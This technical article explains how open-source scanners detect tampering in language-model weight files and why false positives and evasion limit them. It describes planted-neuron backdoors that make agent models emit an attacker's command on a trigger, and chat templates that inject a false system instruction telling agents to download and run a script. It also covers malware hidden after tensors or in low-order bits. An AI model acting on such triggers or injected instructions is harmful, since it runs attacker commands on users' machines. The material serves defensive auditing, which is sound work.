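# Open-source scanners for known signatures in model weights, and the limits set by false positives and evasion

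## What a weight scanner reads and what it looks for

A weight scanner is a program that searches the numbers in a machine-learning model's file for a known pattern. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns input into output. A language model has billions of them, and because they come from training rather than from a programmer, nobody can review them line by line like source code. Someone who can alter the file can therefore hide a backdoor in it, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The altered model will still pass ordinary tests as long as none of them contains the trigger. A pattern can also be legitimate, such as a mark that a company adds to its own model so that it can recognise a copy later.

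Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, where the damage was a mislabelled picture. Backdoors became more dangerous once people connected language models to the command line. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes. Open-source agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent now have many users, who give them access to files, credentials and a shell. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, point out that the model behind such an agent is often an altered version from a public hub such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, rather than the developer's own release. They also made a working agent model write an attacker's command on cue by changing fewer than ten of its neurons. Microsoft, where they work, has not seen an attacker use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft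 researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In 2023, however, the company Mithril Security did upload a tampered model to Hugging Face. It had edited a public model to assert one chosen falsehood, and the edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

A checksum, the usual check on a download, does not help much in detecting malicious weights. It is a short string computed from every byte of a file, so changing one byte changes the string. SHA-256 checksums, the common kind, "verify equality to an expected digest" (Tanveer, 2026, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*), and a checksum supplied with a malicious file will match that file. If an insider alters the weights before release, the official checksum will match the altered version. Cryptographic signing is worth having because it also identifies who vouched for the file, but a known party can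 still sign a bad model.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is one saved copy of a model's weights. The weights are stored in named matrices, several for each layer. For example, the matrix `model.embed_tokens.weight` holds one row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The matrices come with a configuration, a short list of settings, such as the number of layers and their width, that software needs to connect the matrices correctly.

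Three file formats matter most for language models. The simplest is safetensors, whose layout Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation describes in a few lines. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is plain text in JSON notation. The header lists each matrix with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. Everything after the header is raw numbers. A scanner can catch some inconsistencies before reading any weights. For example, a matrix of 49,152 by 576 numbers at four bytes each must occupy exactly 113,246,208 bytes. The format forbids gaps in the data but allows free text in the header. It does not check the values, so a matrix may contain infinities or entries that are not numbers. The configuration is usually in a separate file.

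GGUF is the file format of ggml, a software library for running models. Under its specification, *gguf.md*, the configuration is stored inside the file as a list of keys and values, followed by the names, shapes, number types and positions of the matrices, and then the data. Each matrix starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, 32 by default, and zeros fill the gaps. GGUF files often store weights in compressed number types that use about four bits per weight, and a scanner has to expand these into ordinary numbers before computing anything from them.

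Pickle, the third format, is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a small program, and *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python executes its instructions one after another to rebuild the saved object. Some of those instructions import a function by name and others call it, so a pickle file can run a shell command while it loads, and a careless scan could trigger the attack it was meant to find. PyTorch, the main software framework for building models, now refuses by default to call any function outside a short approved list. A scanner should load pickle files through that restriction or convert them in isolation first. However, when Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, about 15 per cent contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of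 repositories with at least a thousand monthly downloads still held pickle models.

Hugging Face built safetensors to end this risk, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute, but its weights can still encode a backdoor.

### From one neuron to the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which consists of thousands of neurons working in parallel. Many weight scanners search the feed-forward part.

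In most current models a neuron has three weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call two of them reading weights: the gate vector $w_{\text{gate}}$ and the input vector $w_{\text{in}}$. The neuron multiplies each of them with the current residual stream $x$ (after a rescaling step), which measures how far $x$ points in that vector's direction, and combines the results into one number, its activation:

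$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish works as a soft switch. It turns a gate score of 4 into 3.93 and a gate score of −4 into −0.07. If the input score is 2, the activation is about 7.9 in the first case, so the neuron is on, and −0.14 in the second, so it is nearly off. The model then adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's third vector, its output weights.

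After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Because the residual stream is a sum, a last-layer neuron contributes $a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)$ to the logit for token $t$, apart from rescaling. If $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ is 0.5, the neuron that is off changes the logit by almost nothing, while the neuron that is on adds 3.9, which multiplies the token's odds by about fifty relative to a token whose logit the neuron doesn't change.

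A planted neuron is one whose weights somebody rewrote so that its reading weights respond to a trigger's effect on the residual stream and its output weights push the model towards a chosen token. In the file, neuron $n$ occupies row $n$ of the gate matrix, row $n$ of the input matrix (often called "up") and column $n$ of the output matrix (often called "down"). A single layer of an eight-billion-parameter model can have over 12,000 neurons.

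Two weight files can, however, differ in thousands of entries and still produce identical text. Gerstner and Schütze note, for example, that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ doesn't change what the neuron does. A scanner therefore does better with quantities that such a flip leaves unchanged, such as a vector's length.

### How weights change for innocent reasons

Most checkpoints on a public hub differ from some original, and nearly all the differences are harmless. A scanner has to distinguish tampering from these harmless differences.

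Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, and it typically changes a large number of weights slightly. An attacker can also fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, which pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Quantization rounds every weight to a coarser grid so that the model takes less memory. This changes most of the numbers in the file but leaves the model's answers much the same. Merging combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of one original, without further training. It does this by averaging the weights or adding up their differences from the original. Tanveer insists that whether a given backdoor survives any of these operations must be tested in each case.

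A LoRA adapter fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. Each original matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$ to give $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is distributed as a small separate file, which Tanveer counts as an advantage for the defender, who can inspect or remove it on its own. Once someone merges the adapter into the base weights, the defender can no longer detach it.

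A scanner can compute a matrix's singular values, together called its spectrum, directly from the weights. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one direction of the input to one direction of the output and scales it by that piece's singular value. A rank-16 adapter has at most sixteen nonzero singular values. The adapter acts about equally strongly along many directions if these values are similar in size, and mostly along one if the first is much larger than the rest.

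### Signatures, by what the scanner must hold

A signature is a pattern, specified before the scan, whose presence in the weights or their file counts as evidence of a known kind of tampering or origin. A scan for one signature may therefore miss a tampering method that nobody has described yet. A match is not conclusive, because clean models (those believed to lack the signature's cause) can show the same pattern by chance. Signatures differ a good deal in what the person running the scan must already have, which often determines which scans are possible.

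Some scanners need only the model file. They look for bytes where the file format should have none, or for a neuron whose weight vectors are far longer or shorter than those of the other neurons in its layer. Using the model's own neurons as the baseline is convenient, but it can cause false positives because healthy models have unusual neurons too.

A scanner can subtract a reference model's weights from a checkpoint's to see what changed. The reference model is a trusted copy of the original from which the checkpoint supposedly derives. Microsoft recommends this comparison for every checkpoint. According to Pogorelec, its reasoning is that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while planted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Testing whether a model descends from a known ancestor also requires the ancestor's weights. The right copy can be hard to get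 because an uploader may name the wrong base model, or none.

Other scanners learn their signature from examples. A developer trains a classifier on checkpoints labelled as clean or tampered with, and the classifier then scores new checkpoints without needing a reference for each. It may not recognise kinds of tampering that were missing from its training examples.

Scanning for an owner's watermark usually requires a secret key that specifies which weights to read and what pattern to expect in them. The marked weights should look like any others to someone without the key, so only the owner, or somebody the owner trusts with the key, can run that scan.

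The groups overlap in practice. A scanner that computes a score from the file alone still needs a set of clean models to establish which scores are unusually high.

### Tools that look for something else

When Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner in February 2026, it distinguished a model's weights from the code that runs them and said an attacker can tamper with either. Several popular "model scanners", including ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, check only the code. They search model files, mainly pickle files, for dangerous function calls.

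*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) addresses the same threat with a different kind of tool, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. Among 145,000 models from three public hubs, ModelShield detected 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29 per cent of those 41, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. These percentages cover only the models ModelShield caught, so they don't measure how many malicious models all five tools missed.

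None of the five tools can detect a backdoored language model in a safetensors file, because the file contains no code. The running model only does arithmetic and outputs text, and the harm comes later, when an agent program executes that text as a command. A third group of tools, which includes Microsoft's February scanner, looks for backdoors in weights by running the model on selected inputs and checking its responses.

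### Two error rates

Every scanner makes two kinds of mistake, and a report on one should give a rate for each. The detection rate is the share of tampered models that the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector for their own planted neurons on 66 checkpoints, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
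| Tampered | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Clean | 3 | 28 | 31 |

The detection rate is 32 out of 35, or 91.4 per cent, and the false-positive rate is 3 out of 31, or 9.7 per cent. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither gives the chance that a flagged model has been tampered with. That chance also depends on how common tampering is among the models scanned. More than half of the checkpoints in this test had planted neurons, a far higher share than on any public hub.

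The detection and false-positive rates also depend on what counts as a flag. Tanveer tested 22 models, five of them backdoored, with a scanner that both checks a model's weights and runs the model. The scanner labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth, along with all seventeen clean models, "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as a flag, the detection rate is 80 per cent and the false-positive rate is zero. If "suspicious" counts too, both rates are 100 per cent.

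## Checking the file and comparing it with a clean copy

Without doing any statistics, an auditor can determine exactly whether a model file is identical to the developer's release, contains an extra matrix or is longer than it should be. These checks usually take minutes. Subtracting a clean copy's weights takes longer because the auditor has to read both models in full, but it can find edits that leave the file's structure unchanged.

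### The hash and the structural fingerprint

The first step is to compute the file's SHA-256 checksum, also called its hash, and compare it with the one the developer published, preferably in a signed list. A match means the file is the developer's own release. A mismatch means little on a public hub, where every fine-tune and quantized copy has a different hash from the original.

Hashes can also identify known malicious files, but only exact copies. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, describes finding a malicious model in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The hash in Ollama's listing matched a published one, so there was no need to download the model. Files on a hub can change after upload, so the auditor should record which version a hash belongs to. *c4nary*, an open-source tool for auditing GGUF files, can save a file's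 hashes in a manifest and report any later change.

For a fine-tune, the auditor needs a comparison that ignores the values of the weights. *weightprobe*, an open-source command-line tool, computes a fingerprint for this purpose from a directory of safetensors files, reading only the file headers and the configuration. The fingerprint is a hash of the list of tensors (the arrays of numbers, mostly matrices, that make up the model), whether an adapter file is present, and the configuration, except for seven fields that can differ between harmless copies, such as the version of the software that saved the model.

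Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in existing matrices without adding new matrices, so a fine-tune should have the same fingerprint as its original. In the attack that weightprobe targets, the attacker inserts a small adapter, typically about 150 kilobytes, between two layers of a clean model. When a trigger appears in the input, the adapter alters the residual stream so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The adapter's tensors change the fingerprint. In the documentation's example, the clean directory has 290 tensors, while the suspect one has 293 and a new file called `adapter.safetensors`. The tool lists these differences if the auditor has the clean directory and not just its fingerprint.

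A mismatch can have a harmless cause. For example, adding words to a model's vocabulary changes its configuration. A match is weak evidence of safety, because a poisoned fine-tune, a planted neuron and an adapter already merged into the base weights all leave the fingerprint unchanged. One of the seven fields that weightprobe ignores, `auto_map`, names Python files in the repository that the loading software may run, so an auditor has to review that code separately.

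For GGUF files, c4nary checks whether the configuration agrees with the tensors. For example, the declared number of layers must match the number present, and no tensor's data may run past the end of the file. A failed check means the file is inconsistent, so false positives should be very rare. But c4nary never reads the weights, and according to its documentation, "a poisoned model is structurally identical to a clean one". It also skips these structural checks when it scans a model remotely, because it downloads only the header. Its report lists which parts it examined and which it skipped, and an auditor should read that list before treating a report with no findings as a clean result.

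### Data outside the tensors

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a security project called Malspark and found attackers using GGUF files to carry malware (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Of those repositories, 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). The scan fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file, which avoided downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights. It also analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A chat template is a small program, stored in the GGUF header, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.

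Düzgün excluded research samples and security tests by hand, which left five malicious models from two accounts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the next day. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

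Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after its last tensor. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header lists, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing by itself. Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates. On 26 November, it replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. Running the command would extract and start the hidden program. A scan of the templates alone would have found nothing on 25 November, though the program was already in both files.

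The other account, timdedid, used a template that inserted a false system instruction whenever the user's message contained "What is". The instruction was for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This account hid no program, and neither attack depended on the weights.

Bytes after the last tensor are easy to find. The auditor can use the positions and sizes in the header to calculate where the data should end, then compare this with the file's length. Suppose the last tensor ends at byte 5,600,000,000 and the file is 5,611,470,000 bytes long. The format has no legitimate use for the extra 11.47 million bytes, since padding normally accounts for a few dozen at most. The safetensors loader prevents this problem by rejecting any file whose tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header.

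This check works whatever the extra bytes contain. Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after the program in one file and compressed the program in the other, which removed the byte patterns that malware scanners look for. Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, as Cornelißen points out, and most language models are larger.

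Düzgün also released GGUF Radar (`gguf-radar`), an open-source tool that looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild the file without the hidden bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. Düzgün published four rules with it for YARA, a program that matches files against written descriptions of malware. Local Model Watch lists other hiding places that Düzgün demonstrated only in the lab. One is the padding between the header and the weights, which an attacker can enlarge to several megabytes. Another is a block of compressed weights whose shared scaling factor is zero, so the numbers stored in it have no effect. Both are easy to check for, because padding should be short and contain only zeros, and a block with a scale of zero should normally contain zeros too.

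GGUF Radar's repository dates only from 27 November, and Cornelißen, who had not tested the tool, advises reading the code first and running it in isolation. The count of five malicious models doesn't give the tool's false-positive rate, since Düzgün reached it only after manual review. The developer of c4nary has published a fuller test of template rules, on 137,698 templates from Hugging Face. The strictest rules flagged 28 repositories, and review found that all 28 templates contained what the rules were written to detect, though they appeared to be tests or research samples rather than attacks. The false-positive count was therefore zero, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because the developer had already corrected earlier versions of the rules using false alarms from the same site.

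### Searching the weights for known bytes

An attacker can also hide a program among the weights without changing the file's length. A scanner can look for it by searching every byte for the pattern that marks the start of a program. Promptfoo says its scanner, ModelAudit, searches pickle files for embedded executables and uses the machine-learning context to reduce false positives, which is a necessary step in this kind of search.

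A byte has 256 possible values, so a given pattern of $k$ bytes has a chance of $1/256^k$ of appearing at any one position in random data. In a file of $N$ random bytes, it should turn up about $N/256^k$ times. For a 16-gigabyte file, roughly the size of an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, this gives:

| Length of pattern | Expected chance matches in 16 GB |
|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 244,141 |
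| 4 bytes | 3.7 |
| 8 bytes | 0.0000000009 |

Windows programs begin with the two bytes MZ. A scanner that reported every MZ would produce about 244,000 false alarms on a 16-gigabyte file of random bytes. Linux programs begin with four fixed bytes, which would still appear by chance in about 98 per cent of such files. An eight-byte pattern would appear by chance in about one such file in a billion. A useful rule therefore needs a long pattern, or several short ones at the right distances from each other.

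The bytes in real weights are far from random. Many models store each weight as a bfloat16, a two-byte number with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent sets the number's rough size as a power of two, and the mantissa gives its finer digits. Most weights in a model are similar in size, so they share a few exponents. In each of the six largest groups of weights in the language model Nemotron-H-8B, *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponents covered at least 99 per cent of the weights. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that *ZipServ* (2026) analysed, the three most common exponents covered more than 67 per cent of the weights. By contrast, *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that signs and mantissas are spread fairly evenly over their possible values.

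Some patterns are therefore much rarer in weights than the table implies, and others are much more common. If the letters MZ filled one bfloat16 weight, stored in the usual order with the low byte first, its value would be about 14 quadrillion. If they straddled two weights, the first would be over a hundred million in magnitude. Trained weights are mostly well below one in magnitude, so MZ should hardly ever occur in the weights of a clean bfloat16 file, and even a single match is worth investigating. A two-byte pattern that encodes an ordinary weight can be far more common. If a fifth of eight billion weights share that weight's exponent, the pattern will appear about 6.25 million times, about 26 times as often as in random bytes.

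The number format also changes these figures. When a file packs two 4-bit weights into each byte, any byte can occur, including those that spell MZ. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) found that a few of the sixteen possible 4-bit values are much more common than the rest, so the bytes are still not uniformly distributed. Counting matches in clean models of the same format is therefore safer than calculating an expected number by assuming the bytes are uniformly random.

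### Payloads in the low-order bits

Searching for known bytes fails if the attacker splits the program across many weights. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that a neural network could carry malware in its parameters by overwriting entire weights that mattered little. In one case, 36.9 megabytes of malware reduced a model's accuracy by only about 1 per cent, according to *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023). That paper used a simpler method, overwriting the lowest-order bits of all the weights in a layer, and hid significant amounts of data in every model it tested. A follow-up, *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), tested more types of model and could usually hide a lot of data with no significant loss of accuracy.

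Low-order bits are the last binary digits of a number and have little effect on its value. Changing the lowest bit of a bfloat16 weight alters it by at most 0.8 per cent. In the 32-bit format, which has 23 mantissa bits, changing the lowest eight alters a weight by at most about 0.003 per cent. An eight-billion-parameter model can hold a gigabyte of hidden data at one bit per weight.

Statistics can help detect crude versions of this attack. Compressed or encrypted data looks random, so if it replaced whole bfloat16 weights, only about 4 per cent of the new weights would have one of the eleven usual exponents, compared with 99 per cent before. Data hidden in the mantissa is much harder to detect because the bits there already look nearly random. *LCT* calculated that for normally distributed numbers in bfloat16, the sign and mantissa together carry only 0.081 bits less information than eight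 random bits would, which leaves a scanner very little to measure. *ModelAudit* includes a check for unusual weight distributions, but its documentation gives this check as an example of "a noisy or slow scanner" that a user might want to turn off.

Attackers can make the data even harder to find or remove by encoding each bit as small changes to many weights and adding error correction. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes MaleficNet, which works this way. Its developers reported that none of the best available malware detectors and statistical tests found the payload.

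An auditor who can't find a payload may still be able to destroy it. Setting the lowest bits of every weight to zero erases data stored there, as *(A)iSpy* (2026) confirmed, but it does not erase data spread over many weights. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes shuffling parameters instead. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the model's behaviour, provided that their rows and columns move together. In the paper's tests, random reordering neutralised the known methods of hiding malware in weights, with minimal effect on the model's performance. The paper recommends doing this to every model from an untrusted source, though it also shows that an attacker can hide data in the order of the parameters.

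Reordering a model's neurons gives no protection against a backdoor, because it preserves everything the model does, including its response to a trigger. It also changes which row belongs to which neuron, so an auditor should compare the model with a clean copy before reordering it.

It is unclear how much low-order payloads matter in practice. Hidden data does nothing until another program or command extracts it, and the extractor may be easier to detect. Mir2k simply appended its malware to the file.

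### Comparing rows with a reference model

A planted neuron adds no bytes to the file and no tensors to the model. To find one with the help of a reference model, the auditor looks at each row of the difference separately. If $w_i$ is row $i$ of a matrix in the reference model and $w'_i$ is the same row in the checkpoint, the row's relative change is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert w'_i - w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

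where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 0.005 means that the row has moved by 0.5 per cent of its own length.

As an invented example, take a gate matrix with 12,288 rows of equal length, one for each neuron in the layer. A harmless fine-tune moves every row by about 0.5 per cent. An attacker then replaces seven rows, and each replacement differs from the original row by as much as that row's own length, a change of 100 per cent. The relative change of the whole matrix is

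$$\sqrt{\frac{12{,}281 \times 0.005^2 + 7 \times 1^2}{12{,}288}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 per cent. A fine-tune with more training could easily produce the same figure by moving every row by 2.4 per cent, so the total doesn't reveal the edit. The average change per row is even less informative, having risen only from 0.5 to 0.56 per cent. But in a list of individual rows, the seven stand out at 200 times the typical change.

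Tools that give one number per matrix can therefore miss a small edit. According to the documentation for version 0.1.1 of weightprobe, a planned mode will measure the cosine distance between each tensor and its clean counterpart. This distance is zero when two tensors point in the same direction and one when they are at right angles. In the example it would be about 0.0003 if the replaced rows kept their original lengths. That is more than an ordinary 0.5 per cent fine-tune would give, but an auditor could notice it only if they knew how much the other matrices had changed.

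The auditor should repeat the calculation for the rows of the input matrix and the columns of the output matrix, which hold each neuron's other weights. An attacker who plants a neuron will usually rewrite all three of its vectors, so seven large changes at the same positions in all three matrices are much stronger evidence of planted neurons than seven in one matrix. A poisoned fine-tune or a merged adapter may leave no such outliers, because it can move thousands of rows slightly in a common direction. The singular values of the difference between the file and the clean copy are a better way to detect that kind of change.

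Large changes to a few rows of the embedding matrix can be innocent too. Developers often reserve unused tokens in a model's vocabulary, and someone who fine-tunes the model may give them a meaning, such as marking the start of a tool's output. The rows for those tokens can then change far more than the others. The comparison shows the auditor which rows to investigate, but not what the changes do.

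### What breaks the comparison

Subtracting the wrong original gives meaningless results. Rows from two unrelated models are usually almost at right angles, so if their lengths are equal, each row appears to have changed by about 141 per cent. The seven edited rows in the example would then not stand out. An auditor who sees changes of that size everywhere should suspect the reference before the checkpoint. The mistake is harder to notice when the reference is a close relative, such as an earlier release, because the differences may look like those from heavy fine-tuning.

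The malicious models in Düzgün's scan show how unreliable names can be. One of timdedid's repositories had "qwen3.8" in its name, but the file was a copy of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. One of Mir2k's had "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated" in its name. "Abliterated" means somebody edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Comparing such a model with the original Qwen release would reveal that edit along with any tampering, so a trusted copy of the abliterated version is a better reference.

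Quantization adds a rounding error to every row. Suppose a simple 4-bit scheme spaces its sixteen values evenly between −2.5 and 2.5 standard deviations of the weights. The typical error is then about 10 per cent of a weight's typical size, or twenty times the change from the fine-tune in the example. Seven rows that changed by 100 per cent would still be visible, but the rounding error would hide an edit of 5 per cent. If the uploader has stated the quantization method and settings, the auditor can often solve this by quantizing the reference model in the same way before comparing the two.

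Merging mixes the changes from several models. If somebody averages the tampered checkpoint equally with a clean fine-tune of the same original, the seven rows will differ from the original by about half as much as before. In an equal average of ten models, they will differ by about a tenth as much, and the other nine models will add changes of their own. To separate these changes, the auditor needs every model in the merge and the proportions used.

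Reordering the neurons also makes nearly every row look replaced. The auditor can try to match each row with the most similar row in the reference before subtracting. This works well when most neurons have changed little, as in an ordinary fine-tune.

No calculation can correct for a reference that an insider altered before release. Many uploads have no usable reference, sometimes because the developer has withdrawn the original. Scanners such as Neural Sentinel look for planted neurons using the checkpoint alone.

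## Searching for planted neurons without a clean copy

An auditor without a clean copy can still compare a checkpoint's neurons with one another, but this helps only if planted neurons look different from healthy ones. The main evidence that they do comes from Zeng and colleagues, who developed a method of planting neurons, called Lazarus, and a detector for it. The detector examines one file at a time, without a clean copy.

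### The trace of a planted neuron

Lazarus rewrites about one neuron for each token of the attacker's command, all in the model's last feed-forward layer. These neurons stay close to zero on ordinary input. When the trigger appears, they switch on one at a time, and each pushes the model strongly towards a single token until the command is complete. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from NVIDIA, seven neurons out of more than 12,000 were enough to produce the command in at least 98.8 per cent of test sessions that contained the trigger.

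Using the model is unlikely to reveal the edit. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons had to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a remote script. Benchmark scores hardly change either. On Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, the clean version of Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions solved 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

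A weight scanner can make little use of the fact that planted neurons are nearly always off, because a neuron's activity depends on the input and isn't recorded in the file. Very small weights are a poor substitute as a sign of tampering, because their frequency varies so much between unedited models. Tanveer counted the matrix rows in which at least 80 per cent of the weights were below 0.01 in magnitude, and found that they made up about 0.009 per cent of the rows in Phi-4-mini and 37.5 per cent in Gemma-2. The strength and direction of a neuron's effect are more promising, since both depend on the weights.

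### Why whole-layer statistics are too coarse

The simplest outlier scan compares whole layers. mlab-sh's *assay*, a small open-source scanner for model files, does this when run with `--deep`. For each matrix, it computes statistics such as the mean weight, the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and rises when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It then looks for layers whose statistics are far from the median layer's, by default more than five median absolute deviations (MADs) away. One MAD is the typical distance from the median.

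The documentation gives results for GPT-2, an ordinary language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Two of its twelve layers exceed the threshold. Layer 3 has a mean kurtosis of 120, which is 6.0 MADs from the median. Layer 11, the last layer because numbering starts at zero, has a length of 840.7, which is 7.3 MADs from the median. The tool rates both findings as low severity, adds the note "worth a human look, not a verdict", and still marks the safetensors file as clean. That is sensible because the layers of a trained model normally differ, and nothing in the file shows whether a peak is natural.

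A scan at this level would also miss a handful of planted neurons. Suppose the 3,072 neurons in one GPT-2 layer all have equally long weight vectors, and an attacker triples the length of seven of them. The layer's overall length would rise by less than 1 per cent, whereas the longest layer in the unedited model is already 6.8 per cent longer than the shortest. If the weights were normally distributed before the edit, their excess kurtosis would rise from zero to about 0.4, far below the 120 found in layer 3 of the unedited model.

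The tool also has a `compare` mode for auditors with a reference model. mlab-sh ran it on GPT-2 and a copy in which one matrix in layer 5 had been multiplied by four. Layer 5 stood out by 12 MADs and layers 3 and 11 did not stand out, so their peaks in the standalone scan came from GPT-2 itself. For GGUF files, the tool doesn't yet compute weight statistics for matrices stored as "k-quants", a common family of compressed number types. It examines only the structure of those matrices.

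### Matching output weights to tokens

To find planted neurons, a scanner has to look at neurons individually. The following test is an illustration, although one of the measurements in the Lazarus detector resembles it. A planted neuron in the last layer pushes the model towards one token, so its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ should point partly in the same direction as that token's vector $u_t$ in the unembedding matrix. The cosine of the angle between them measures this:

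$$\cos(w_{\text{out}}, u_t) = \frac{w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t}{\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \, \lVert u_t \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The auditor computes the cosine for every pair of neuron and token, then looks at the largest.

To interpret that number, it helps to know what pure chance would give. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in either direction. But 12,000 neurons and 150,000 tokens make 1.8 billion pairs, and the largest of so many values will be well above the typical one. For $M$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, a standard approximation is

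$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 21.3}{4096}} \approx 0.10$$

A cosine of 0.12 would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 random models of this size. If a planted neuron's output weights are an equal mixture of its token's direction and a direction at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.71, about seven times the largest value expected by chance. The scan reads about 1.3 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, and a graphics card can make the 1.8 billion comparisons in seconds.

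Training tends to align the last layer's neurons with tokens, because their output goes almost directly into the token scores. A healthy neuron may have learned to promote one common word, or several spellings of the same word, and its output weights will then point towards those tokens just as a planted neuron's do. Cosines well above 0.10 are therefore normal in a clean model, and this test can raise false alarms that would almost never occur if healthy neurons had random weights.

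Tokens with similar uses have similar vectors, so the token vectors don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If the neurons and tokens varied along only 500 of those dimensions, the largest cosine expected by chance would be about 0.27.

Token vectors can also share a common component, which causes a subtler kind of false alarm. A neuron that points along this component has a high cosine with every token in the vocabulary, but it adds the same amount to all the logits and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the average token vector from each token's vector before computing the cosine. They also adjust the output weights for the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding matrix.

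These corrections reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. When Zeng and colleagues used token alignment as the only feature, it flagged 27 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones.

### What the Lazarus detector computes

The full detector combines token alignment with four other features, all from the last feed-forward layer. Zeng and colleagues derived three of the five by using their mathematical account of the attack to work out what pattern the edit would leave. The other two came from consulting a language model that had information about the code, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown method would not have.

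The three features from the mathematics all describe a single neuron, the one with the longest output vector in the layer:

- *Write magnitude* is how unusual that length is compared with the rest of the layer. A planted neuron needs a strong push to beat every competing token.
- *Token alignment* is the largest cosine between the neuron's output vector and any token's vector, with the corrections described above. For a single neuron, random vectors would give a maximum of about 0.07.
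- *Gate and up alignment* is the cosine between the neuron's two reading vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, which Lazarus edits tend to leave pointing in similar directions.

If a healthy neuron has the longest output vector, all three features describe the wrong neuron. The two features from the language model avoid this by scoring every neuron in the layer and keeping the most extreme score.

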